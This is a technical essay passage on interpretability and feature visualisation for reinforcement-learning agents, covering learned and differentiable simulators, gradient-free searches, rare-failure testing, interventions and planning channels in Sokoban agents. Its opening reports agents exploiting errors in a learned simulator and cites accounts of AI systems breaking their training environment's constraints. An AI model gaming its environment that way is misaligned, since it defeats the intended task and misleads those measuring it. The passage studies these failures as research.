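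The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the imitation from firing. Sometimes a fireball began to form and the agent's movements made it vanish. When the imitation's randomness was set low, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 timesteps there but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that acted at random. To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random, which made its mistakes harder to exploit. At their best setting, the agent averaged 918 timesteps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

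This is a common outcome of optimisation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including several in which a system broke the intended constraints of its training environment. Gradient ascent exposed the same weakness in Filan's reward predictor by finding frames with impossibly high predicted rewards.

Feature visualisation through a simulator may be even more exposed to the simulator's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent found the errors by evolutionary search, which tries out variations without gradients. Gradient ascent on a latent vector directly computes which change to the simulated world would raise the activation most, and that change may well be an error. A search for high-value rollouts in CoinRun, for example, might find one where a buzzsaw fades from view just before the agent reaches it, and the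 frames could look entirely normal.

Keeping the latent vector close to those of recorded rollouts should reduce the risk. Adding noise to the simulation should also help, because a rollout then has to activate the neuron under many slight variations, as with random shifts for images. Neither measure guarantees that the rollout could happen.

### Replaying the rollout in the real environment

The direct check is to reproduce the rollout in the real game and see whether the neuron still fires. It needs no gradients:

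1. Put the real game into the state that the optimised rollout starts from, and give the agent the same starting hidden state.
2. Play the actions from the simulated rollout and feed the agent the frames that the real game produces.
3. Measure the neuron at the timestep where it fired in the simulation.
4. Start again from the same state, let the agent choose its own actions, and measure the neuron once more.

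The run with fixed actions tests the simulator, because any difference in the frames comes from the simulator. The run with free actions tests whether the agent would reach this situation in the real game. The second run can fail even if the first succeeds. For example, a small error in the simulated frames might have made the agent jump when it would not have done so in the real game.

Rollouts from an imperfect simulator normally lose some activation when replayed in the real game, so the researcher also needs to replay unoptimised rollouts for comparison. If these keep 90% of their simulated activation while the optimised ones keep 30%, the search has probably exploited the simulator. If both keep 90%, the visualisations describe the agent in its actual environment.

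The starting state is the hard part, because an optimised latent vector describes a simulated level that may not match any real one. The researcher could build a level by hand from the simulated frames, or restrict the search to starting points taken from recorded play. The second option is easier to check, but it rules out some of the unfamiliar situations that make synthesis attractive.

No one appears to have published a feature visualisation study that replays optimised rollouts in the real environment. Sharkey's team examined how the simulator behaved with different agents, but its draft doesn't report replaying optimised rollouts in CoinRun. Huber and colleagues fed their generated frames back to the agents, which tests how an agent responds to a frame but not whether the game could produce it.

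The check also covers only the result of a search. Checking an attribution, such as the claim that a buzzsaw caused a jump, requires a second real run without the buzzsaw.

### Environments written to be differentiable

Researchers can avoid the errors of a learned simulator by studying agents in an environment whose own code supplies derivatives, such as Brax or MuJoCo XLA (MJX), a version of the widely used robotics simulator MuJoCo. They then differentiate the environment in which the agent acts, so there are no errors from a learned imitation to exploit.

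The gradients can still be wrong. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) simulated objects thrown onto a surface in MJX and compared MJX's gradients with the results of small changes to the throw. The two disagreed for hard surfaces, because MJX advances in fixed steps of 0.002 seconds, which are too long to capture a hard impact accurately.

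Some methods of simulating a bounce even give a gradient with the wrong sign. Suppose a ball moves down from height $q$ at speed 1, without gravity, then bounces and moves back up at the same speed. At time 3 its height is $3 - q$, so the derivative with respect to $q$ is −1. A simulator with fixed steps reverses the ball's velocity at the end of whichever step contains the impact. If the ball starts slightly higher, the reversal still happens at the same step, so the whole path shifts up by the same amount and the computed derivative is +1. Shorter steps do not correct the sign with this kind of collision.

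MJX treats contacts more like stiff springs, and shorter time steps improve its gradients. Paulus and colleagues therefore adapted the step length to the situation, which brought the gradients close to the measured values.

They also dealt with missed contacts. If one billiard ball misses another, the gradient of the second ball's final position with respect to the shot is zero. They run the normal simulation but compute the gradient as if nearby objects exerted a weak force on each other, which gives a search a nonzero gradient to follow. Using this gradient for attribution would be a mistake, because the map would show one ball influencing another that it never touched.

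Other zero gradients are correct. Shu and colleagues give the example of a ball that comes to rest in the same place on a table whatever height it is dropped from, so no method can find a nonzero gradient with respect to the height.

Driving is a promising case because a car's motion is mostly smooth. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool, 2024) trained driving agents by backpropagating through a simulator based on recorded traffic. Like many agents in robotics, these agents receive positions and speeds rather than images and choose continuous actions such as steering angles, which avoids both discrete actions and the need to generate realistic images. An agent that sees through a camera would also need a differentiable renderer.

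These environments could also help test learned simulators. A researcher could train a network to imitate a Brax task, then compare the network's gradients with Brax's at each step. This would directly measure how far the network's gradients can be trusted, at least for smooth physics.

### What recent learned simulators add

Learned simulators have improved greatly since 2021. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley et al., 2024) introduced DIAMOND, which generates each Atari frame by removing noise in a few steps, based on the four previous frames and actions. It preserves small details that earlier simulators confused, such as whether an object is an enemy or a reward. Agents trained only inside it reached an average score of 1.46, where 1 is human level, on a benchmark that allows two hours of real play per game.

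Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), simulates Minecraft. People playing inside the simulation could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator. An agent trained in Dreamer 4's simulation from recorded play, without practice in the real game, sometimes obtained diamonds, which takes a long series of steps. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (August 2025) generates a world from a written description, and a user can explore it for a few minutes.

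The weaknesses of Sharkey's simulator, such as its blurry frames and difficulty with richer games, therefore seem less likely to be permanent. But simulators still have short memories. DIAMOND receives only four frames, Dreamer 4 receives 9.6 seconds of play, and Google DeepMind says that Genie 3 retains what it has shown for up to about a minute. If an agent in Dreamer 4's simulation leaves a torch as a marker and returns after a minute, the torch may be gone, which would erase the agent's external memory just as an unrealistic frame would.

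High scores are also weak evidence that a simulator's gradients can be trusted. DIAMOND and Dreamer 4 train their agents by comparing sampled outcomes, without backpropagating through the simulated frames, so useless gradients would not lower either score. Methods that differentiate a learned model usually backpropagate through only a few steps, as Metz and colleagues note, and use a value function to estimate the return from later steps.

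Accurate frames do not guarantee accurate gradients either. A simulator's error could be like the ripple in Metz's function, too small to notice in any frame but steep enough to dominate the gradient. Even smooth errors build up over successive steps. In the earlier toy loop, the learned imitation's gradient is about 2% too large at step 2 and 17% at step 20.

Someone who wants to use a new simulator for feature visualisation therefore needs a measurement of how well its gradients predict the effect of small changes in the real game, which the simulator's developers have little reason to publish. Until that measurement is available, it is safer to search in the simulator and confirm the results in the real game. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) proposes a similar approach to training, with most practice in a learned simulator and occasional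 checks in reality.

### Agents with a world model of their own

Some agents already contain a learned simulator. Sharkey's team hoped this would make a separate one largely unnecessary, because researchers could optimise rollouts in the agent's own model.

Such rollouts are useful for showing what the agent expects to happen, but the model's errors may be the ones the researcher needs to find. Suppose a driving agent has learned that pedestrians never step into the road. Its model shares this error and will not generate a pedestrian who does, so a search for dangerous situations will miss this one and the rollouts will look safe.

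External memory could disappear in the same way. An agent may use the nearest wall to decide where to turn even if its model predicts the corridor's walls poorly. Some models produce no frames for researchers to inspect. The model in MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, predicts only rewards, values and the agent's choices of move.

A separate simulator trained on data from many agents is less likely to have the same gaps as the agent's model. The researcher can start both models from the same situation, give them the same actions, and look for where their predictions start to differ. If the separate simulator predicts a pedestrian in the road and the agent's model predicts an empty road, a run in the real environment can show which is right.

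## Working with the real environment: search and intervention

A researcher who can run the real game many times does not need its derivatives. The researcher chooses a starting situation, lets the agent play, and records the neuron's activation at the end. This treats the agent and game together as a single function from starting situation to activation, and the researcher searches for starting situations that make the activation high. Because the rollouts come from the game itself and not from a network that imitates it, every rollout from a legal starting situation can really happen.

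### A gradient from whole runs

The score-function estimator obtains a gradient from such runs. Instead of a single starting state, the researcher works with a probability distribution over starting states, $p_\theta(s_1)$, and adjusts its settings $\theta$. If $\pi$ again stands for the agent's action probabilities and $P$ for the environment's own probabilities, a rollout $\tau$ occurs with probability

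$$p_\theta(\tau) = p_\theta(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Let $F(\tau)$ be the neuron's activation at the last step $T$. Its average is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)F(\tau)$. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,F(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s_1)\big].$$

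The last step works because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the first term of that sum contains $\theta$. The terms for the game and for the agent's choices have zero gradient with respect to $\theta$, so the step holds even if the game contains thresholds or the agent samples discrete actions.

In the switch example, the lamp came on only when the starting state $s$ was above 0.5, and the exact gradient at $s = 0.4$ was −0.5, which led the search away from the switch. Now let $s$ come from a normal distribution with mean $m = 0.4$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$. The derivative of the log probability with respect to the mean is $(s - m)/\sigma^2$, so each run contributes

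$$h_2 \cdot \frac{s - m}{\sigma^2}.$$

A run from $s = 0.6$ turns the lamp on and reaches $h_2 = 0.7$. Its start lies above the mean, so its contribution is $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$. A run from $s = 0.3$ reaches $-0.15$ and contributes $-0.15 \times (-2.5)$, or about 0.4. A run from $s = 0.45$ contributes about −0.3. Over many runs the average is about +1.26, and the search moves towards the switch. (About 2% of the draws fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and this calculation applies the same rules to them.)

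The figure is easy to check. The lamp comes on in about 31% of runs, and that share rises at a rate of 1.76 per unit increase in the mean. The memory route subtracts 0.5.

The estimate describes the average over the whole spread of starts, and the best mean for a wide spread is not the best single start. The true maximum is just above 0.5. With $\sigma = 0.2$, ascent settles at a mean of about 0.83, because a mean nearer to 0.5 would leave the lamp off in too many runs. With $\sigma = 0.05$, it settles at about 0.62. But if the search begins at 0.4 with $\sigma = 0.02$, the lamp almost never comes on, and the gradient is −0.5 again. A sensible search therefore starts with a wide spread, narrows it later, and keeps the best individual run.

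### What the estimate costs

A single run gives an unreliable estimate of the gradient. In the switch example, the estimates from individual runs have a standard deviation of about 1.9 around the average of 1.26, and roughly one in five has the wrong sign. Even with only one input number, it takes about 220 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

A constant in the activation makes this far worse. If the neuron had a resting activation of 10, the gradient would stay the same, but the standard deviation would rise to about 51 and the same accuracy would take about 167,000 runs. The standard remedy is to replace $F$ with $F - b$, where $b$ is a baseline. This leaves the average unchanged, because starts above and below the mean cancel out. With the average activation as the baseline, about 140 runs are enough, whatever the resting activation.

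The number of runs needed also grows with the number of inputs. If the activation is a linear function of $d$ numbers and the researcher uses the best baseline, the squared error of an estimate from $n$ runs is $(d+1)/n$ times the squared length of the true gradient. With $n = d + 1$ runs, the estimated direction is typically about 45 degrees off. Reaching that accuracy takes about 12,000 runs per step for the pixels of a CoinRun frame, and about 100 for a latent vector of 100 numbers. Backpropagation, where it works, needs one backward pass. A generator was useful with gradients because it kept images realistic, and here it also makes the search practical by reducing the number of inputs.

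The agent's own randomness allows a different use of the same identity. Suppose the researcher edits the first frame $x$ and leaves the game's state alone. The frame affects which actions the agent is likely to take, and the agent's network is differentiable, so

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[F] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_x F + F\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\nabla_x \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary backpropagation with the later frames held fixed, which covers the memory route. The sum covers the action route, including everything the game does in response. This is a special case of the general rule that Schulman, Heess and colleagues derived in 2015.

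Suppose the agent in the switch example sees 0.4 and presses the switch with probability 0.3, and that this probability rises at a rate of 2 with the observed value. After a press, $h_2$ is 0.8, and the run contributes $0.8 \times 2/0.3 \approx 5.33$ to the sum. Without a press, $h_2$ is −0.2, and the run contributes $-0.2 \times (-2/0.7) \approx 0.57$. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 2. Adding the memory route's −0.5 gives the correct derivative, 1.5.

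So in principle, the complete effect of a frame on a later neuron can be estimated without a simulator. In practice, every sampled action adds noise to the estimate, which is a serious problem over hundreds of steps. The estimate also depends on the agent sometimes taking actions other than its most probable one. If the agent takes its most probable action with probability 0.99 at each step, about 82% of twenty-step rollouts contain no other action.

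### Evolving whole worlds

Evolutionary methods search similarly, usually without computing a gradient. A genetic algorithm tries a batch of candidates, keeps the best, combines them and makes small random changes. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws candidates from a normal distribution, moves the distribution's centre towards the best ones, and stretches the distribution along directions that have led to better candidates. It uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a high resting activation would not harm the search.

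Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied CMA-ES to environments. They trained a VAE on worlds from a hand-written level generator, so that a latent vector $z$ decodes into a complete world $G(z)$, such as a race track. The agent then plays in that world, and the search looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z\; M\big(G(z), \mathcal{T}(z)\big),$$

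where $\mathcal{T}(z)$ is the set of resulting rollouts and $M$ is any score computed from them. As an alternative to CMA-ES, they also used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a cheap statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next candidate.

Rupprecht's team trained a VAE to generate a frame with no history, whereas Everett's VAE generates the setting from which the real environment produces all the frames.

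In a racing game, the search found a track with many sharp corners on which the agent consistently crashed and earned a reward of 0.13, and a simple, nearly rectangular track on which it earned 0.99. In a game where four agents harvest resources that grow back faster when others are nearby, the average reward was 0.61. The search found a world that cut it to 0.05 by spreading the resources out, and one that raised it to 0.92 by grouping them and removing walls. These worlds are easy to understand, and someone who knew the rules of the harvesting game could have predicted the ones found there. Everett and colleagues don't compare the search with random sampling, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

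New racing agents trained on crash-prone tracks crashed in 4% of episodes instead of 11%, but they earned 5% less reward because they drove more slowly.

The scores $M$ in these experiments all measure performance, such as reward, crash rate or equality between agents. The formula would also work with a neuron's activation as $M$, since the software could record the network's activations during the rollouts as easily as the rewards.

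### Searching for rare failures

A search needs some sign that it is getting closer, which rare events don't provide. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for starting conditions that make a well-trained agent fail catastrophically. One agent had to keep a simulated humanoid body on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once every 110,000 episodes, so another 300,000 episodes of random testing would still have had a 7% chance of showing no fall.

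Uesato and colleagues used records of earlier versions of an agent to find failures in the final version. The earlier versions fail much more often, and training has already produced the records. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To test the final agent, they drew many ordinary starting conditions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. They repeated this until the agent failed.

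For the median of five humanoid agents, finding a failure this way took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For agents driving a simulated racing car, it took 5 instead of 1,000. The median saving per agent was a factor of 3,100 for the humanoids and 198 for the drivers. The humanoid predictor took 70 minutes to train, after which finding a fall took about 6 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing. A simpler method, replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, often worked well too. But it never found a failure for one humanoid agent, because that agent had learned to handle those conditions.

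All of this depends on the final agent failing in ways related to how its predecessors failed. If training removes the old weaknesses and leaves a new one, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places.

They also estimated how often the agent fails in normal use. Testing mostly hard cases exaggerates the failure rate, so they weighted each result to correct for this. If the method chooses some kind of start 100 times as often as it would normally occur, a failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

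The same correction would be valuable in feature visualisation. A rollout that strongly activates a neuron may show something the agent meets in every level or in only one in a million, and the rollout alone is not enough to tell which.

Like Everett's, this search targets performance rather than an internal neuron. Activations are often easier to search for than failures because they vary by degrees, so even a weakly firing neuron gives the search a direction. But a ReLU neuron that outputs exactly zero in nearly every rollout is as difficult as a rare fall. Earlier, weaker versions of the agent would help less with such a neuron than with failures, because the neuron may have responded to something different at that stage of training.

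### Neurons that offer no gradient

Neuroscientists cannot get derivatives from a brain, so they have searched without them for inputs that excite individual neurons. Traditionally they chose pictures by hand, guided by a hypothesis such as "this neuron responds to faces". According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, responses to broad sets of images often do not fit such hypotheses, and a single neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

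Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, showed generated images to awake macaque monkeys and measured how strongly a neuron fired at each one. A genetic algorithm then produced the next batch of latent vectors from those whose images had made the neuron fire most. The evolved images excited neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. The similarity of a new image to the evolved ones also predicted how the neuron would respond to it, which is a kind of support that images made for artificial networks often lack.

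Recording time limits such experiments, so the method's inventors tested it more thoroughly on artificial networks, without using the available gradients. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) allowed 10,000 image presentations per unit, in 500 generations of 20. The evolved image for a classifier's goldfish output unit gave an activation of 72.42, compared with 30.67 for the best of 10,000 random photographs and 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million.

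Evolved images also activated units more strongly than the best of the 1.4 million photographs in most layers of several networks, though not in the early layers of two of them. Searches from different random starts reached similar activations, but their images differed in detail. When Xiao and Kreiman blended two such images in latent space, the halfway image excited units in later layers less than either original. This suggests that a unit may have several separate kinds of preferred image, and that a single search will show only one.

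The generator still restricts what can appear. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later study that used the same kind of generator on sites in the visual cortex, points out that it can produce pictures that resemble no particular object. It can also combine contours, spots, colours and textures in a vast number of ways, many of which recall objects or parts of them. This flexibility suits a search for unfamiliar features, but it would be a drawback for CoinRun, where the result has to be a playable level.

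The alternative to evolutionary search is to use a differentiable model of the brain. The researcher records the brain's responses to many images, trains a network to predict them, uses the network's gradient to synthesise images that increase the predicted response, and shows those images to the real brain. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* calls this an "inception loop". In that study, researchers showed mice 5,100 natural images while recording thousands of neurons, trained convolutional networks on the responses, and tested the synthesised images on the same neurons.

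Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, did this with people in a brain scanner. They used linear regression to predict the scanner's measurements from about 78,000 features per film frame, taken from the image classifier Inception V3. They then ran 2,500 steps of gradient ascent with random transformations and a Fourier basis, much as Olah's team had done for InceptionV1. Images optimised for a face-selective region contained eyes and mouths.

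Two participants viewed images made for each of five brain regions. In both participants, the same four regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person but only in one for the other. Images optimised for the average of four people also worked on four different people, with significant differences in three regions. Shinkle and Lescroart prefer a stand-in to genetic algorithms partly because the algorithms require so many repeated measurements.

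Researchers could build the same kind of stand-in for an agent. They would record thousands of rollouts, train a network to predict the neuron's final activation directly from the level's layout, and use that network's gradient to search for a level with a higher predicted activation. The network would not have to draw frames or keep track of a game, so it might be much easier to train than the simulator that Sharkey's team built. It would not show what happens between the starting layout and the final activation, but running the proposed level in the real game would show this, along with the neuron's true activation. Neuroscientists routinely do the equivalent by testing proposed stimuli on real neurons.

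The comparison with brains is limited. In these experiments, the subject responds directly to an image, so the stimulus does not depend on the subject's actions. The brain is the unknown part, whereas a game-playing agent's network is fully known and the game is unknown. A search that needs only a starting point and a measurement works in both cases, but rollouts are longer, more variable and harder to specify than images.

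| Search | What it varies | What it tries to raise | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Latent vector of a world | Rewards, crashes and similar scores | Performance |
| Uesato and colleagues | Starting conditions | Chance of a failure | Performance |
| Xiao and Kreiman | Latent vector of an image | Activation of a unit in an image network | Internal neuron |
| Ponce and colleagues | Latent vector of an image | Firing of a monkey's neuron | Internal neuron |
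| Shinkle and Lescroart | An image | Predicted response of a brain region | Internal response |

None of these studies combines a search over environments with a target inside the agent. Each has been done separately, and nothing in principle prevents combining them. At 10,000 rollouts per neuron, the search would need only modest compute in CoinRun, which runs quickly on a computer. On a physical robot with one-minute rollouts, a single neuron would take about a week of continuous operation.

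### Changing one thing and running again

A search can turn up something nobody had thought of, but it does not show which part of the result matters. A search for levels that excite a supposed coin neuron would probably return levels with a coin beside the end wall. To find out whether the neuron responds to the coin or the wall, someone has to remove the coin and run the level again. This experiment requires a hypothesis, but no gradient or activation-maximising image.

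Déletang and colleagues built a method for studying agents by making such changes. They treat all the randomness in a rollout as the result of one seed. With the seed fixed, the agent and the environment become deterministic, so the researcher can rewind to any step, change one thing and run forward again. Any difference between the two rollouts comes from the change. Their experiments altered only the environment and the agent's position in it, though they note that one could also alter the agent's internal state.

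One test separates a cause from something that merely accompanies it. An agent in a T-shaped maze has to find a reward pill, and in ordinary mazes the type of floor always matches the side where the pill lies. Agent A was trained only on these mazes, and agent B on every combination of floor and pill position. In ordinary mazes, both went to the correct end at least 98.7% of the time, so their behaviour there did not distinguish them.

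The experimenters then placed the pill independently of the floor. In their notation, $\mathrm{do}(R = \text{left})$ means that someone has put the pill on the left, as opposed to finding it there. If $F$ is the floor and $T$ is the end the agent reaches,

$$P\big(T = \text{left} \mid \mathrm{do}(R = \text{left})\big) = \sum_f P(T = \text{left} \mid F = f, R = \text{left})\,P(F = f).$$

An agent that follows only the floor goes left on one type and right on the other. The two types are equally common, so the sum is about 0.5. The experiment gave 0.536 for agent A and 0.996 for agent B. When the experimenters changed the floor instead, agent A followed it almost every time and agent B was close to chance. Moving the coin in CoinRun similarly exposed the same flaw in agents that ran past it.

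Another test shows how an average can hide a failure. An agent trained with rewards only in the southern quarter of a room reached the reward 96.5% of the time in its usual test. Its success rate fell to 23% when the experimenters put the reward in the north, to 51% in the east and to 71% in the west.

In the same set of experiments, researchers pushed an agent to the opposite wall of the maze and found that it kept a memory outside the network. They had to suspect that the agent was using the wall before they could test for it. If the agent had stored the cue less obviously, for instance in the timing of its steps, the push might have left that trace intact, and they could have wrongly concluded that the memory was inside the network.

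These experiments can explain a neuron's activity as well as the agent's behaviour. The researcher records the neuron in both rollouts and takes the difference, which shows what made it fire in that particular run. Replaying recorded actions can also separate the memory route from the action route. In the switch example, a start of $s = 0.6$ leads to a press of 1.2, a lit lamp and $h_2 = 0.7$. Changing the start to 0.4 and letting the agent act freely gives $h_2 = -0.2$. Changing the start to 0.4 but replaying the original press keeps the lamp on and gives $h_2 = 0.8$. The memory route therefore accounts for a change of +0.1 and the action route for a change of −1.0. Backpropagation missed the action route's effect because no small change in the start turns the lamp off.

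The method tests only one change at a time, and a rollout contains many things to change. It can also miss a neuron's causes when either one is enough to make it fire. If the neuron fires for a coin or a wall and both are present, removing only one has no effect. The researcher also needs control over the game's internal state, which a commercial simulator or the physical world may not provide.

### Reading and editing a plan

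Researchers can also intervene inside the network and let the edited agent continue in the real game. Hilton's team edited weights to remove a buzzsaw direction, and Sharkey's team swapped directions in the hidden state. The most thorough work of this kind is on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level impossible to finish.

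The agents use a recurrent design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), with three layers that each run three times before every move. The network's hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. The researchers wanted to know whether the agents plan ahead even though they contain no explicit model of the game.

Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a score $w_k \cdot g$ for each class $k$ from the 32 numbers $g$ at one square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, or "never", and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board, so the information comes from the agent's computation and not just from the board. Drawn as arrows over the board, the predictions form connected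 routes from boxes to targets, and they become more accurate when the agent has extra time before moving.

A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the agent uses it, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels. In one set, the agent could take a short or a long route, and in the other, it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chooses the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations $g$ at the squares on the short route, and a direction vector to those at the start of the long one ($g' = g + w_k$). They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

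| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly work. Untrained probes scored high enough to show why the comparison was necessary, since almost any disturbance will sometimes push the agent off the short route. Their scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five probes.

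Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. They adjusted the size of each edit to the situation. For a probe vector $p$ and a target score $\alpha$, the smallest change to the hidden state $h$ that reaches the target is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\, \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

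For $h = (1, 2)$, $p = (2, 0)$ and $\alpha = 10$, the current score is 2 and the edit moves $h$ to $(5, 2)$. If the score is already above 10, the edit leaves $h$ unchanged.

Editing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when all three alternative directions were tried and a success was counted for any that did not obviously ruin the level. Editing the agent's own predicted direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the second method, even though the probe for that direction decoded well. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 72.3 out of 100, against 86.4 for boxes. A probe for the next box to move scored 74.2 but had a causal effect of only 5.5%. Information that is easy to read from a network can therefore have little influence when edited.

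This seems to contradict the table's success rates above 90% for the agent's route, but the experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy. Bush's team built levels with two workable routes and edited a series of squares at every step. Taufeeque's team edited only the current square, and they point out that this left contradictory information on the others. In difficult levels, the agent also usually formed a better plan as soon as the editing stopped. An edit may therefore fail only because it was incomplete.

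Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a further reason in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent's own route matters only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test did not separate those moments from the rest. They also found that probes were unnecessary, because single channels of the hidden state hold the plan. A high value at a square in one of these "path channels" means a box or the agent will move from that square in the channel's direction. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels.

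To test this classification, they erased what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which cut it by 41.3%. They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action. This succeeded in 86.3% of cases for box channels and 53.2% for agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. Editing the channels that collect the next action just before the output succeeded in 99.7% of cases.

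These channels are much easier to read than the single neurons of the CoinRun agent. One likely reason is that Sokoban is played on a grid and the network has a matching grid of activations. The first stage of the network is also linear, so its gradient is the same for every input. Multiplying its weights together gives one pattern of 9 by 9 squares per channel, which shows exactly what excites the channel at that stage, without gradient ascent or noise. These patterns start a route next to a box or a target. Other weights extend the route square by square, and negative values at walls stop it.

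Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to make a new prediction. If those weights build the route, strengthening them should help the agent hold longer routes. The agent had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but multiplying the weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 by 40 level.

Editing the hidden state can reveal only what is stored there. The method suits Sokoban because the whole board is always visible, so the agent has little reason to store information in the environment. It would have found no trace of the cue in the maze agent that had no internal memory. Even in Sokoban, some causes of the agent's behaviour involve the environment. The 2024 study found that the agent often walks in circles before a move it cannot take back, and that its plan changes 60% faster while it does so. The agent apparently uses these harmless moves to gain time to compute, but they look pointless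 when positions are examined one at a time.

The 2025 study also left 21 channels unlabelled because inspection revealed no pattern in them. A search would be most useful for these channels, since there is no specific hypothesis to test. Sokoban suits this kind of search because it is deterministic, runs quickly and has a large supply of generated levels. A researcher could search for levels that maximise one channel's activation at some point in a real game, look for what those levels have in common, and then remove it to see whether the activation falls.
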